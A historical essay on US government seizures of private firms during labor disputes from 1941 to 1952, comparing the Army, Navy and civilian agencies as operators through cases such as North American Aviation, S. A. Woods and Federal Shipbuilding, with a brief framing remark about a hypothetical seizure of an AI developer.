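# Military and Civilian Agencies as Operators of Seized Firms in the United States

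## How a federal seizure worked and who could be put in charge

Between 1941 and 1952 Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman seized several dozen private businesses, including coal mines, railroads, aircraft plants and a mail-order company, mostly during labor disputes. In such a seizure the federal government takes temporary possession and control of a business, usually without taking ownership. Shareholders keep their shares, and the government returns the property once the trouble has passed. For each seizure, the president had to name a department or office to take possession and keep the business running. This operating agency was often the Army or the Navy, but it could also be the Interior Department, the Commerce Department or a wartime transport office. A president who seized a company that trains the most capable AI models would also have to choose an operating agency.

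### Why seizures happened

Most of the seizures followed from a wartime bargain between unions and employers. On December 17, 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt brought leaders of labor, industry and the public to Washington. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), they agreed to have no strikes or lockouts for the rest of the war and to have a board settle labor disputes. Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board on January 12, 1942.

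The board, whose members came from labor, management and the general public, ruled on wages and on the standing of unions. It often ordered maintenance of membership, a clause that obliges workers who belong to a union to stay in it until the contract ends. The board called its decisions orders, but it had no power to enforce them. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the Army's official history of its wartime dealings with labor, notes that the board therefore wrote in broad terms and trusted employer and union to agree on the details. If either refused outright, only the president could act.

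Both owners and unions refused to comply with the board's rulings. Sewell Avery, the head of the mail-order company Montgomery Ward, fought the board for years. Workers at a Western Electric plant in Baltimore and on Philadelphia's transit lines went on strike because the board had ruled against racial segregation.

At first the government seized plants to restart production. According to Fairchild and Grossman, that was the only reason the Army took over North American Aviation's plant at Inglewood, California, in June 1941. In August 1942 the Army took over the S. A. Woods Machine Company in Boston, where nobody had stopped work. The owners had rejected a board order, and officials expected a strike if the government let the refusal stand. By November 1943 seizure had become the means of enforcing the board's decisions, and the Army was seizing leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts,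 whose product went into pocketbooks and other civilian goods.

The best list of these cases comes from Justice Felix Frankfurter, who attached it to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel case of 1952. A count of its rows gives 63 seizures in labor disputes from 1941 to 1950. For twelve of them Frankfurter recorded no stoppage at all, and in eight of those twelve the operating agency put into force terms that the War Labor Board had recommended. (One of the twelve looks like a slip. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, date a strike by the company's Chicago union to April 12, 1944, about two weeks before the government moved in.)

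### The law behind the orders

Congress gave the president the power to seize plants fifteen months before the United States entered the war. Under section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of September 16, 1940, the law that began the peacetime draft, he could "take immediate possession" of a plant if its owner refused to fill a government order or to put it ahead of other work. The owner would receive "fair and just" compensation. The provision suited cases in which a manufacturer defied the government, but not obviously strikes, in which the owner might be eager to fill the order but have no workers.

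Roosevelt seized struck plants anyway. Frankfurter lists no named statute as the authority for any of the eight labor seizures before the summer of 1943. Roosevelt invoked the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as Commander in Chief. For the three plants he took in 1941, he added that the government had contracts with the companies and owned machinery, materials or half-built ships on the premises. Fairchild and Grossman give the 1940 Act as the authority for one of those three, the aircraft-parts maker Air Associates, but Roosevelt did not cite it in the order.

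On June 25, 1943, Congress explicitly authorized seizures over labor disturbances in the War Labor Disputes Act, also known as the Smith-Connally Act. Section 3 covered any plant, mine or facility whose output might be useful to the war effort. Before seizing one, the president had to find and proclaim that a labor disturbance had interrupted operations, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that only seizure would keep the facility running. The operating agency had to keep the existing terms of employment unless the War Labor Board approved a change, and it had to return the facility within 60 days after output recovered. Section 6 made it a crime to instigate a strike at a seized facility, though individual workers could still quit.

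These powers lapsed at the end of 1946. For railroads, Truman relied instead on a clause in an Army appropriations act of August 29, 1916, which let the president take over transport systems through the Secretary of War "in time of war". He used it in May 1948, almost three years after the fighting ended. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis 1948), a law-review study, explains that he could do so because the United States had not yet signed peace treaties and was technically still at war, though it considers the authority weak.

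Presidents have also claimed an inherent power, based on their office rather than any statute, to seize businesses in an emergency. Attorney General Francis Biddle made this claim in April 1944, when Roosevelt wanted to take over Montgomery Ward. Biddle argued that the 1943 Act allowed the seizure, and that a president's constitutional powers, taken together, also allowed him in wartime to take "reasonable steps to prevent nation-wide labor disturbances". A district judge rejected both arguments, an appeals court ruled for the government on the statute alone, and the war ended before the Supreme Court could rule (Waxman and Weitzman). Truman relied on inherent power again when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and lost in court.

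### One seizure, step by step

Seizures usually started at the War Labor Board. When a company or union refused to comply with a board order, the board certified the dispute, or formally referred it to the president. The president could then act within a day. The board issued its order to S. A. Woods on August 1, 1942, and certified the company's refusal on August 18. Roosevelt signed the seizure order on August 19.

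A small case from Ohio shows what such an order contained. On October 27, 1944, a strike began at machine shops in Toledo. Frankfurter listed it as jurisdictional, meaning the dispute was between unions, not with the employers. On November 3, Roosevelt issued *Executive Order 9496* (1944), which ordered the seizure of eight Toledo companies, including the car maker Willys-Overland. He began with the findings that Congress required, stating that the plants made things useful to the war, that a labor disturbance had interrupted or threatened their work, and that the delay would hurt the war effort.

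He then directed the Secretary of War to take possession, and "to operate or to arrange for the operation of the plants and facilities" as the Secretary thought necessary. The Secretary could work through "any persons or instrumentalities that he may designate", hire people, exercise the companies' contract rights and "do any other thing that he may deem necessary". Read alone, this first paragraph gives the Secretary almost unlimited discretion.

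The order's later paragraphs limit much of this authority. The Secretary had to run the plants on the terms of employment "in effect at the time possession thereof is taken", subject to changes by the War Labor Board. He had to let the owners' managers continue their "managerial functions to the maximum degree possible". He could protect the plants, the workers, and "their families and homes". Other federal agencies had to help him, and Roosevelt named the draft system and the Justice Department among them as a threat to strikers. In the San Francisco machine-shop dispute of 1944, for example, workers who refused overtime lost draft deferments, gasoline rations and job referrals.

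According to Willcox and Landis, the government usually began a seizure with an American flag, a few placards and a handful of officers. In many cases the Secretary then appointed the company's president or another of its executives as the government's manager, so the same person stayed in the same office but now answered to Washington.

Roosevelt's last paragraph required the Secretary to end possession within 60 days "after he determines that the productive efficiency of the plant" had returned to its earlier level. In Toledo the Army took over on November 4, the strike ended on the 5th, and the Army left on the 6th without changing any terms of employment. Other seizures lasted for years. The 60 days began only when the Secretary made this finding, so he largely controlled the timing. If an owner still rejected the board's terms, returning the plant early would only have revived the dispute.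 The Army kept S. A. Woods until the end of August 1945, long after it had much need for the company's shells.

### Nominal and direct operation

In nominal operation, managers stay on as the government's agents. Willcox and Landis thought this so common that they called wartime seizure, as a rule, "little more than a formal gesture". Under the orders and regulations they surveyed, existing contracts stayed in force and the company went on paying federal, state and local taxes. Its workers kept their right to bargain collectively, along with social security and workers' compensation, and did not become civil servants. A plant executive could not bind the United States unless the operating agency had specifically directed him to.

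In direct operation, the agency replaces the managers, brings in another company, or gives the daily orders itself. Agencies usually did this because the owner was the one refusing to cooperate. The president then tended to leave out the promise to let managers carry on, since the government had to overrule them. Fairchild and Grossman describe several cases. At Air Associates, the War Department pressed the directors until they replaced the company's leadership. At S. A. Woods, where the president and vice president held a controlling interest and would not cooperate, the department hired the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, to run the plant for the rest of the war. At Montgomery Ward, which the Army took over in December 1944, officers discharged store managers and impounded the company's records.

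Frankfurter also listed eight wartime seizures that arose from causes other than labor disputes, including poor management, late deliveries and apparent bribes. In all eight the government took more than nominal control. Depending on the case, it installed new directors, put in the Navy Secretary's own people or supervised the firm through them, hired an outside shipbuilder, or, at a state power project in Oklahoma, replaced the management altogether.

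Willcox and Landis quote the labor economist Edwin Witte, who wrote in 1947 that wartime strikers always went back to work under seizure, except for the anthracite coal miners in 1945. But Frankfurter marked twelve seizures in which a stoppage continued after the government had taken possession, sometimes for days and sometimes for weeks. Willcox and Landis did not expect nominal operation, with its flag and placards, to be enough in peacetime, without wartime patriotism. Strikers might see it as a sham in which the same employer went on profiting while they worked for the old wages. Yet Willcox and Landis also thought it hardly practicable to put a full hierarchy of officials in charge of a business that had to keep running. They proposed replacing only the top executive, with a government manager who had no tie to either side, and keeping the rest of the management. This is a sensible compromise,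 but they were proposing it for future seizures and had no test of it to report.

### What the choice of agency changed in law

On paper, the choice of operator changed little. About eleven weeks before the Toledo order, Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Navy to take over 99 machine shops and other firms in and around San Francisco. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9466* (1944) matches the Toledo order almost clause for clause, with the same broad powers, the same instruction to leave managers in place, and the same 60 days. The main difference is that the Navy had to apply terms the War Labor Board had already set, whereas the Army in Toledo froze the existing terms.

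The limits in the 1943 Act applied to a seized plant whichever department ran it. Section 9 of the 1940 Act had the president manufacture in a seized plant through the Army or the Navy, but in practice that wording did not confine the choice to the armed services. Roosevelt cited the 1943 Act when he gave the coal mines to the Interior Department in November 1943, and Truman cited section 9, as amended by the 1943 Act, when he gave the meatpacking plants to the Agriculture Department in 1946. For transport, the 1916 law specified the Secretary of War. To give a railroad or a trucking line to the Office of Defense Transportation, the civilian office that oversaw wartime transport, Roosevelt and Truman also cited the First War Powers Act of 1941, which let the president move functions from one agency to another.

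The 1952 steel order did differ in substance, because Truman let the Secretary of Commerce set terms of employment himself. Under the 1943 Act, only the War Labor Board could change those terms. But the Act had expired by 1952, so the choice of Commerce did not cause the difference. Soldiers could also take part in a seizure run by a civilian agency, as they did when the Commerce Department took over Montgomery Ward in April 1944.

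### Seizures by operating agency

Frankfurter's list has no column for the operating agency, but Willcox and Landis supply most of that information. They write that the orders usually named the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and that the major exceptions were coal (Interior), Montgomery Ward in April 1944 (Commerce), meatpacking (Agriculture) and transport (the Office of Defense Transportation). The table uses their account to sort Frankfurter's 63 labor seizures by agency. It also adds the steel mills seized in 1952, which his list omits because they were the subject of the case.

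| Operating agency | Labor seizures, 1941–1952 | Typical properties |
|---|---|---|
| Army or Navy, with possible exceptions | 38 | Aircraft plants, shipyards, machine shops, textile mills, refineries; Montgomery Ward from December 1944 |
| Office of Defense Transportation, in most cases | 13 | Trucking lines, city transit, tugboats, single railroads; the national railroads in 1946 |
| Army, under the 1916 transport law | 4 | National railroads in 1943–44, 1948 and 1950–52; the Rock Island railroad in 1950–52 |
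| Interior Department | 6 | Coal mines |
| Commerce Department | 2 | Montgomery Ward in April 1944; steel mills in 1952 |
| Agriculture Department | 1 | Meatpacking plants |
| Total | 64 | |

The top two rows are the least certain. The Army certainly had at least eleven of the 38, including two that Roosevelt assigned to the Secretary of War: a Montgomery Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois (*Executive Order 9443*, 1944) and an International Nickel plant in West Virginia (*Executive Order 9473*, 1944). But Willcox and Landis list only the major exceptions, so a few of the 38, such as oil plants, may have gone to smaller wartime offices. The Army also ran at least one of the thirteen transport cases, Philadelphia's transit system in August 1944.

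Totals also vary with what the counter treats as one seizure. Frankfurter gave a single row to the 99 firms around San Francisco and another to the anthracite mines that Roosevelt took in seven orders in 1944, but he listed the soft-coal and anthracite seizures of spring 1945 separately. Waxman and Weitzman's figure of more than four dozen labor seizures during the Second World War fits his list, which has 51 up to Japan's surrender. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967), the standard book on the subject, has the longest count, with 71 seizures in an appendix. Frankfurter's rows from 1941 on also add up to 71, but eight of those had nothing to do with labor disputes. If Blackman counted only labor disputes, as his title suggests, the two lists must differ. Adding the steel mills and three seizures of 1917 and 1918 that Frankfurter attributed at least partly to labor trouble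 would make up four of the eight.

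## The Army at factories, 1941 to 1945

Before it seized its first plant, the War Department, which ran the Army until 1947, tried to leave labor disputes to the Labor Department and other civilian agencies. It departed from that policy in August 1940, when workers at Boeing, then the only maker of the B-17 bomber, threatened to strike over pay. The department sent its labor specialist, Major Simpson, to Seattle, where he helped to find a wage that both sides accepted. In November he tried to settle a strike at Vultee Aircraft in Los Angeles that had idled more than five thousand people. The company accepted his proposals at once, but the union rejected them, mainly because of an arbitration clause, and complained about his conduct. The department recalled him and relieved him of active duty. Within a week of his departure, the two sides settled on terms close to his.

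After the Vultee strike, the War Department told its officers not to mediate, suggest terms or voice any opinion that might look partial. It was also studying plant seizures, but nobody drafted the results until mid-June 1941, after the Army had taken over its first factory.

### North American Aviation, June 1941

North American Aviation made about a fifth of all American military planes at its Inglewood plant and held government contracts worth about $200 million. The United Auto Workers, part of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), beat a machinists' union from the older American Federation of Labor (AFL) in a contest to represent the plant's workers (L.A. Daily Mirror, *North American Aviation Strike*, 2011). The winning union then asked for a general raise. Talks with the company broke down in late May, and the dispute went to the National Defense Mediation Board, which Roosevelt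 had created in March and which was a forerunner of the War Labor Board. The workers struck before the board had finished its work on the dispute. In *Executive Order 8773* (1941), Roosevelt accused them of breaking an agreement that their own representatives had made.

The police could not reopen the plant. On June 9, some 2,000 pickets kept about 1,000 men from going in, according to *Strike Broken*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The police used tear gas, but the pickets regrouped and threw the gas bombs back. Colonel Branshaw, the Army's commander in the area, reported that the situation was beyond control and advised using troops. Roosevelt signed the seizure order that morning. He told the Secretary of War to run the plant, hire a civilian adviser on labor relations, and protect workers who went back.

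Soldiers cleared the streets. They arrested a number of strikers, took them to Fort MacArthur, and kept pickets a mile from the plant, according to press captions in Calisphere (1941), a California photograph archive. On June 10, men who had returned were finishing training planes while soldiers stood by with fixed bayonets (Calisphere, 1941). The next day, union leaders told an open-air rally "you can't beat the Army", and workers filed back through the gates while guards searched their lunch kits (Calisphere, 1941). Branshaw telegraphed Washington, "Strike broken wide open," and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, released the telegram to the press. Attorney General Robert Jackson said that events at Inglewood looked more like an insurrection than a strike, according to *Army Takes Over Plant* in Papers Past.

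Aircraft workers held draft deferments because of their jobs, so strikers who lost their jobs at North American also risked being drafted. Fairchild and Grossman write that the Army disliked using the draft against strikers, and that Congress and the public opposed it.

Because the company was not defying the government, the Army did not need to replace its managers. It did discipline workers, suspending seven "pending investigation", according to Calisphere's *Strikers suspended at aviation plant* (1941). Wilson (1941), in *Army Keeps Its Bayonets Poised at North American*, claimed that the colonel fully controlled hiring and firing, and that more than 3,000 soldiers were still at the plant almost a week after the strike had ended. Wilson was writing for a left-wing paper that strongly opposed the seizure, and he compared the plant to a Gestapo camp. But the Army itself announced the suspensions,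 and they support at least part of his claim about the colonel's control.

Fairchild and Grossman confirm that the workers came back and production resumed. *FDR Forced to Send In Military During 1941 North American Aviation Strike*, a less reliable account on the website Tally Ho Chap, adds that output was normal by June 12 and that the troops left shortly after July 1, when workers approved a new contract with the raises they had struck for. If that account is right, the soldiers ended the strike in a few days, but it took the raises to settle the dispute.

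### Air Associates, October to December 1941

Employers could obstruct production too. In June 1941 the Western Cartridge Company of Illinois, which made scarce small-arms ammunition, refused to accept a pro-union ruling by the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that runs union elections. An officer told one of its executives, "We cannot take sides in these controversies." But Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, ordered the Army's chief of ordnance to prepare to take over the plant. By the end of July the company had conceded enough to avert a strike.

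Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker in Bendix, New Jersey, had Army contracts worth about $1.4 million and substantial Navy orders. The United Auto Workers won an election there by 206 votes to 188, according to Baird's *A Tale of Infamy* (1992). Baird, an economist hostile to unions, worked partly from papers he received from the widow of F. Leroy Hill, the company's president. He says the National Labor Relations Board rigged the vote by excluding workers who opposed the union. Fairchild and Grossman, who relied on the Army's files, blame Hill's management for repeatedly challenging the result and refusing to cooperate with mediators.

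Workers struck for the second time on September 30, and Hill hired replacements for them all. The Mediation Board told him to take the strikers back at once, even if this meant dismissing the replacements. He would agree only to reinstate them within 30 days.

Accounts differ on how the strike affected production. Baird says the replacements raised output to record levels. Roosevelt found in *Executive Order 8928* (1941) that the company's refusal to accept the board's terms had impaired production and that a complete stoppage was imminent. Baird's chronology largely resolves the conflict. On October 23 some 2,000 pickets surrounded the plant, and the sheriff gave up trying to get workers through. The pickets were now blocking production, but Roosevelt held the company responsible because the union had accepted the board's terms and Hill had not.

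War Department officials disagreed about whether the Army should enforce the board's recommendations. The Army Air Forces had warned the company that it might lose its contracts, then found that they could not quickly place the orders elsewhere. With the police losing control, the department recommended seizure on October 30, and Roosevelt signed the order within hours. He authorized the use of troops, which he had not explicitly done at Inglewood.

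Colonel Roy M. Jones, who headed the Air Forces' procurement office for the eastern states, took possession the next morning. Time magazine reported 2,100 soldiers. They set up a machine gun at each entrance and sent strikers and non-strikers home to await instructions, according to the Evening Post's *Arrival of Troops* (1941). The Army then rehired people "as Americans", whichever side they had taken, according to a caption in Utah Digital Newspapers' *As Army Takes Over Air Plant*. This let the strikers return without the Army endorsing either side's account of the dispute.

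Output soon returned to normal. Jones's officers took direct charge of production, and the government supported the company's weak finances with advance payments on its contracts and better terms from its main bank lenders. The War Department also pressed the directors to dismiss Hill and a vice president, Harold Crow, and made this a condition of returning the plant. According to Time, the government had not removed a company's management over a labor dispute since the defense program began, and many people saw doing so as a dangerous precedent.

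The Army would not negotiate the labor contract. It did not want either side to see it as the other's ally, and it believed that the people who would have to live with a contract should write it. The company's new president met with the union, which Hill had been reluctant to do, but was no more willing than Hill to accept its demands. On December 19, with the country at war, one of Stimson's assistants recommended that the Army leave by the end of the month, with or without a contract. By then the Air Forces had decided they could buy the parts elsewhere. The company and the union reached an agreement on December 26, and the Army returned the plant three days later.

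Within three months production had fallen behind again. The Army had chosen the new managers for their willingness to meet a union, and they did meet with one, but production improved only in April 1942, when the old managers regained control. Fairchild and Grossman do not explain the relapse, and a firm that had grown so fast on military orders might have struggled under anyone. Still, the episode suggests that the managers who had made bargaining impossible were also the people who knew how to run the factory.

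### S. A. Woods, 1942 to 1945

The S. A. Woods Machine Company made woodworking machinery and electric motors in South Boston, and added a plant for shells and shot in 1940. The fullest account of its seizure is HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, a podcast that reads at length from Ohly's *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (2000), the Army's history of the seizures. The union at the shell plant wanted maintenance of membership, arbitration of every dispute under the contract, and a way to change production rates when methods or materials changed. The War Labor Board ordered all three. Harry Dodge, the company's president, called the order illegal and invited the board to sue him so the courts could decide. The board declined because it did not think its decisions were subject to review.

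Patterson asked the governor of Massachusetts to reason with Dodge, then sent Dodge a stern telegram. Neither worked. The union stayed on the job because the board had promised to use all the government's powers to enforce the order. Patterson thought that neither a company nor a union could be allowed to defy the board with impunity. In *Executive Order 9225* (1942), Roosevelt directed the Army to carry out the purposes of the board's order as well as to make war materials.

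Major Ralph Gow, an engineer who had been a production manager at the Norton Company before the war, arrived on the evening of August 19 with about 200 military police. The night shift kept working. Dodge said he would cooperate if Gow took only the shell plant. Gow at first took only that plant, but the next day Washington ordered him to take the others. Dodge protested that the other plants made nothing for the war and had no part in the dispute. On August 21 Gow dismissed him and the vice president.

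The Army then had to manage without the owners' cooperation. Dodge's management had decided to end the employees' group insurance, so the officers had to arrange cover with insurers themselves. They put Gow's name on bills and invoices, reassured suppliers and customers, and paid the workers with government checks. Army lawyers also doubted that the government could lawfully carry out the purpose of the seizure. They were unsure whether it could require people on a federal payroll to remain in a union, or use federal money to pay a back-dated raise that the company had promised.

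Hiring another company solved both problems. The Army could not work through the directors, as it had at Air Associates, because Dodge and his vice president controlled the company. Ordnance officers found the Murray Company of Texas, and the department checked its labor record and consulted the union about it before offering Murray the work. The government took control of the property under its power of condemnation and rented the buildings and machines to Murray for a percentage of their appraised value. It sold Murray the inventory at cost, but Murray had to pay for woodworking stock only if it used it. Murray signed a contract with the union that included everything the board had ordered. The military police left in mid-October.

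The Army remained legally responsible for the plant for almost three more years. Its ordnance officers soon wanted to cancel the shell contracts, since they could get shells elsewhere for less. But the lumber industry was short of woodworking machines, and much of it relied on spare parts that only Woods made. Murray would not make these without the more profitable shell work. The department's Labor Branch, with Patterson's support, also argued that closing the plant would damage the government's labor policy. The Army went on buying shells until Germany surrendered.

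Dodge sued after the war, and the company was awarded $889,743.73, according to HUB History. He ran the company until he died in 1957. The Army never again hired an outside company to run a seized plant, although its labor officials thought the Woods case had shown it could be done. The arrangement had worked, but the War Department had needed two months to find an operator and then had to keep that operator supplied with orders.

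Another owner got the early court test that Dodge had wanted, and lost. In April 1944 Colonel Carroll Badeau took over the Ken-Rad Tube and Lamp Corporation, which employed about five thousand people making radio tubes and lamps in Kentucky and Indiana. The company had rejected a wage order from the War Labor Board, and a strike was threatening. It sued Badeau personally. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), Judge Swinford agreed that the company could sue Badeau without suing his superiors. But he held that he could overturn the seizure only if Roosevelt had acted arbitrarily, which the company had not shown. He found that the validity of the wage order did not matter, because Roosevelt could have had other reasons for acting. He also held that if the president could take the plant, he could decide the terms on which the Army ran it. The company had told the court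 that its main objection was to the raises and back pay, but under this ruling it could not accept Army control and reject the board's terms.

### The Salem tanneries and the Fall River mills, 1943 to 1944

The tanneries around Salem made pocketbook leather, so the Army had little military reason to be there. In August 1943 a group of skilled workers left the CIO union and formed their own. Strikes followed, and the new union walked out again that autumn after employers dismissed or laid off two of its members. The strikers ignored the War Labor Board's order to return and then a personal appeal from Roosevelt. Only thirteen of about thirty associated tanneries were on strike, but the board saw the walkout as a direct challenge to the government's no-strike policy.

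On November 20, Roosevelt signed *Possession of leather manufacturing plants* (1943), an executive order covering tanneries in Salem, Peabody and Danvers. The Army, which had not wanted the assignment, took over the plants four days later. The officer in charge may have been a Colonel Pratt, who drew up recommendations for handling the strike. The owners cooperated. When the tanneries reopened on November 26, 82 percent of the workforce reported.

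John Ohly, who later wrote the Army's history of the seizures, was then an official in the War Department's Labor Branch. In an internal memorandum of December 2, he wrote that the department talked publicly about maintaining production, but "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The government's concern was that a stoppage would show that strikers could defy the board.

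The Army asked the War Labor Board for instructions rather than try to settle the quarrel between the unions itself. The instructions in effect barred the breakaway union from recruiting or collecting dues on the premises, and all parties accepted them as a stopgap. The Army considered it neutral to follow the board's instructions, even when they favored the CIO union. Early in December the breakaway union joined the AFL, which Army officials hoped would make it more responsible. They used the opportunity to leave without waiting for the board's final decision, and Roosevelt ordered the plants returned on December 13, in *Relinquishing possession of leather manufacturing plants* (1943).

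In mid-January the board reinstated the two workers, as the strikers had demanded in November, and ordered new union elections for the end of 1944, when the CIO contract expired. Neither union was happy, but nobody struck. Fairchild and Grossman think the seizure helped, partly because it made clear that another strike would bring prosecutions under the War Labor Disputes Act. The board's concession to the strikers probably helped too.

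In February 1944 the Army seized seven textile mills in Fall River, again in a dispute where the unions were the side refusing to comply. The seven made goods only for the civilian luxury trade. Other mills in the town made netting and insect cloth for the military, but they were not part of the dispute.

### How the Army handled labor at seized plants

Even under nominal operation, officers had to decide which labor questions to leave to the company's managers. They first determined the terms of employment in force on the day of the seizure, which the 1943 Act required them to keep. If the Army had seized the plant to enforce a board order that the owner had refused, it published the new terms in writing. Officers sometimes asked the board for clarification because its wording was broad or the plant had changed between the order and the seizure.

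Employers and unions both tried to use the Army to their advantage. When the Army seized a plant because of a strike, employers saw a chance to punish the strike's leaders, dismiss people they considered troublemakers, tighten rules, or undermine the union. When it seized a plant because the employer had defied the board, unions hoped to get rid of hostile supervisors, win more rights for shop stewards, and take old grievances straight to the officers. Because the Army had just made one side give way, the other was likely to expect favors.

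The most immediate danger was that supervisors could punish strikers in revenge while soldiers stood at the gates. The Army normally left shop discipline to managers, but in tense cases it required them to submit any serious penalty for its approval. Fairchild and Grossman judge this an effective restraint. After the first few days, officers could usually drop the requirement and accept the managers' recommendations, and workers could still appeal through the plant's grievance procedure. The Army had been less careful at North American, where it suspended workers itself.

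For ordinary grievances, the Army's involvement depended on the existing contract:

- If the contract required arbitration as a last step, the Army left the negotiations to the company.
- If arbitration was voluntary, the Army ordered the company to accept it once talks had deadlocked.
- If there was no provision for arbitration, the Army joined the final stage of the talks, and normally followed the advice of an impartial person whom a civilian agency had chosen.

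The Army was just as cautious about changing wages or other terms. When unions asked for changes, it referred them to the War Labor Board and commented only on the facts. It would apply for a change itself if the company and the union both wanted one, or if production required it and no serious dispute was likely. When it expected an owner to sue, it sometimes asked the board to get the president's approval first.

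Before leaving a plant, officers were also instructed to clear up grievances, hand over union dues, press for a contract, and meet local union leaders to urge restraint. They were to leave at the end of a shift if government money was paying for operations, and during a shift if company money was. In practice, they often left with some of these tasks undone. Fairchild and Grossman call seizure an "unqualified success" at keeping plants running, but say it enforced labor policy only while it lasted.

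### Why the War Department wanted civilians to take some firms

The War Department accepted that the government sometimes had to seize firms, but objected to the Army doing so when the Army had no direct interest in the product. It tried hard to avoid taking the Salem tanneries, the Fall River mills and Montgomery Ward, arguing each time that a civilian agency should take over. The White House overruled it every time except in April 1944, when the Commerce Department took Montgomery Ward for two weeks and managed it poorly. When the government had to seize the company again that December, officials cited Commerce's failure as proof that only the Army could do the job.

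That December the department gave three reasons against running a mail-order business. It would be an improper military intrusion into civilian life, it would damage the Army's prestige when the Army needed the public's full confidence, and it would take troops away from fighting. Stimson had already made the last argument to Roosevelt in the spring. According to Attorney General Biddle's memoir, which Waxman and Weitzman quote in their Lawfare article, Stimson pleaded that "every man was needed in the war effort" and that the Army must not be sent to do clerks' work.

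The factory cases only modestly support the argument about manpower. The Army used more than 3,000 soldiers at Inglewood, if Wilson's figure is right, and 2,100 at Bendix, but about 200 at S. A. Woods, who left after eight weeks. Where there was no rioting, the Army mostly needed a few officers who understood business and labor law, though these were scarce as well. The worry about prestige is harder to dismiss, because soldiers had an obvious reason to guard a bomber plant in 1941 but no such reason to guard pocketbook leather.

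The department departed from its own principle at S. A. Woods, where Patterson and the Labor Branch kept the Army in place for the sake of labor policy. Fairchild and Grossman suggest that the department may have given up resisting by then, having failed to keep the Army out of Salem, Fall River and Montgomery Ward. Its leaders had all along wanted a national service law instead, which would have let the government direct civilians into war work, but Congress never passed one.

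## The Navy at shipyards, aircraft plants and machine shops

The Navy knew its shipbuilders unusually well for a customer. It owned several yards and, according to *The construction of USS Atlanta and the Navy seizure of Federal Shipbuilding* (Winkler, 2014), used them before the war to hold down private builders' prices. Its officers wrote detailed specifications and tested what they bought. A June 1940 law also let the Secretary of the Navy negotiate contracts without competitive bids and pay for a builder's facilities, according to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a chapter on the Navy's wartime buying. The first firm Roosevelt ordered the Navy to seize, in August 1941, was a shipyard building two Navy cruisers.

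### Federal Shipbuilding, August 1941 to January 1942

The Federal Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel, employed about 16,000 people at Kearny, New Jersey. Its president, Lynn Korndorff, had recognized Local 16 of the CIO's shipbuilding union in 1937, after a three-day strike. The union won 4,683 of the 5,712 votes in a March 1940 election, but only a minority of the workers paid dues. It wanted a contract that made membership a condition of employment, but Korndorff would not accept one.

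In June 1941 the union promised not to strike for two years, as part of an agreement for the Atlantic coast that raised wages by 12 percent. Time's *Navy Moves In* (1941) explains that this made membership more urgent, because the union's leaders had given up their only weapon and feared that the company would whittle away their members or that the AFL would recruit them. The National Defense Mediation Board proposed maintenance of membership as a compromise, with the company deducting members' dues from their pay. The union rejected this twice before accepting it. Korndorff turned it down, arguing that a worker should be free to decide whether to belong to a union. On the night of August 6 the midnight shift stayed away from work.

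Both sides then asked the government to take the yard. The union told the press that it wanted a takeover more than anything else, according to The Harvard Crimson. Korndorff flew to Washington, found little sympathy there, and offered the yard to the Navy on August 11. Winkler thinks Korndorff sensed that Roosevelt would otherwise act against him. New Jersey's governor, Charles Edison, a former Secretary of the Navy, objected that government operation put labor, industry and the public in "the gravest danger" and offered to mediate. Roosevelt, who had been at sea meeting Winston Churchill, hesitated because Federal had such a good production record. He made a last appeal to both sides on August 19 and signed the seizure order on August 23.

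In *Executive Order 8868*, Roosevelt (1941) blamed the strike on the company's refusal of the board's recommendation. He told the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, to employ a civilian adviser on industrial relations, but did not tell him whether to apply the recommendation. That afternoon Adlai Stevenson, then Knox's special assistant, met senior Navy officials, and they agreed to keep the wages, hours and working conditions from before the strike. They also agreed to make no commitment on the membership clause, since they had no instructions about it.

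The Navy sent Rear Admiral Harold Bowen to Kearny without troops. Bowen was an engineer who directed the Naval Research Laboratory and had earlier headed the bureau responsible for warships' machinery. The cruisers at Kearny used the high-pressure boilers that the Navy had adopted while he headed that bureau. He arrived on Sunday, August 24, expecting trouble from the strikers and none from the management. Instead, smiling pickets waved American flags and let his car through, while Korndorff talked as if the seizure were still negotiable and said he would need two weeks to restart the yard. Korndorff gave way after James Forrestal, the Under Secretary of the Navy, arrived. The union voted to end the strike, and Bowen planned to have nearly everyone back at work by Tuesday.

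Time compared the Kearny seizure with the Army's seizure of North American Aviation in June. This time, it wrote, labor cheered while management "just abdicated", and the government looked likely to run the plant for the rest of the war. Winkler also reports that officials expected to keep the Kearny plant for a long time, whereas the Army had returned North American once the company and the union had signed a contract.

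Bowen ran the yard directly. He removed Korndorff and his inner circle, kept most of the other managers, and hired Arthur Andersen to audit the books. He spent much of his time walking through the shops and talking to foremen and workers. According to Winkler, he wanted to make the yard more efficient and profitable partly so that U.S. Steel would have no grounds to sue when it got the property back.

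The union had welcomed Admiral Bowen, assuming he would apply the membership clause, but he never did. When it asked, he replied that he had no instructions and wrote to Knox for guidance. In September Knox told him to refer such requests to the Mediation Board. The board investigated, then directed Bowen to dismiss workers who had let their membership lapse. Bowen forwarded this to Knox, adding that only Knox or the president could give him such an order. Knox put the board's direction in his desk and ignored it. At the end of October, when the union asked Bowen to consult it about shift changes, he wrote that he had no authority to recognize any union as the workers' bargaining agent.

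The Navy considered keeping the old terms neutral, because enforcing the clause would have meant taking sides. But union security was the only issue in the strike, so keeping the old terms gave the company what it wanted. It also left the union with less formal standing than under Korndorff, who had at least recognized it. Bowen later joked that he had met the union socially but never recognized it, while Korndorff had done the reverse. Winkler thinks Knox, a pro-business Republican, did not want to carry out the board's ruling.

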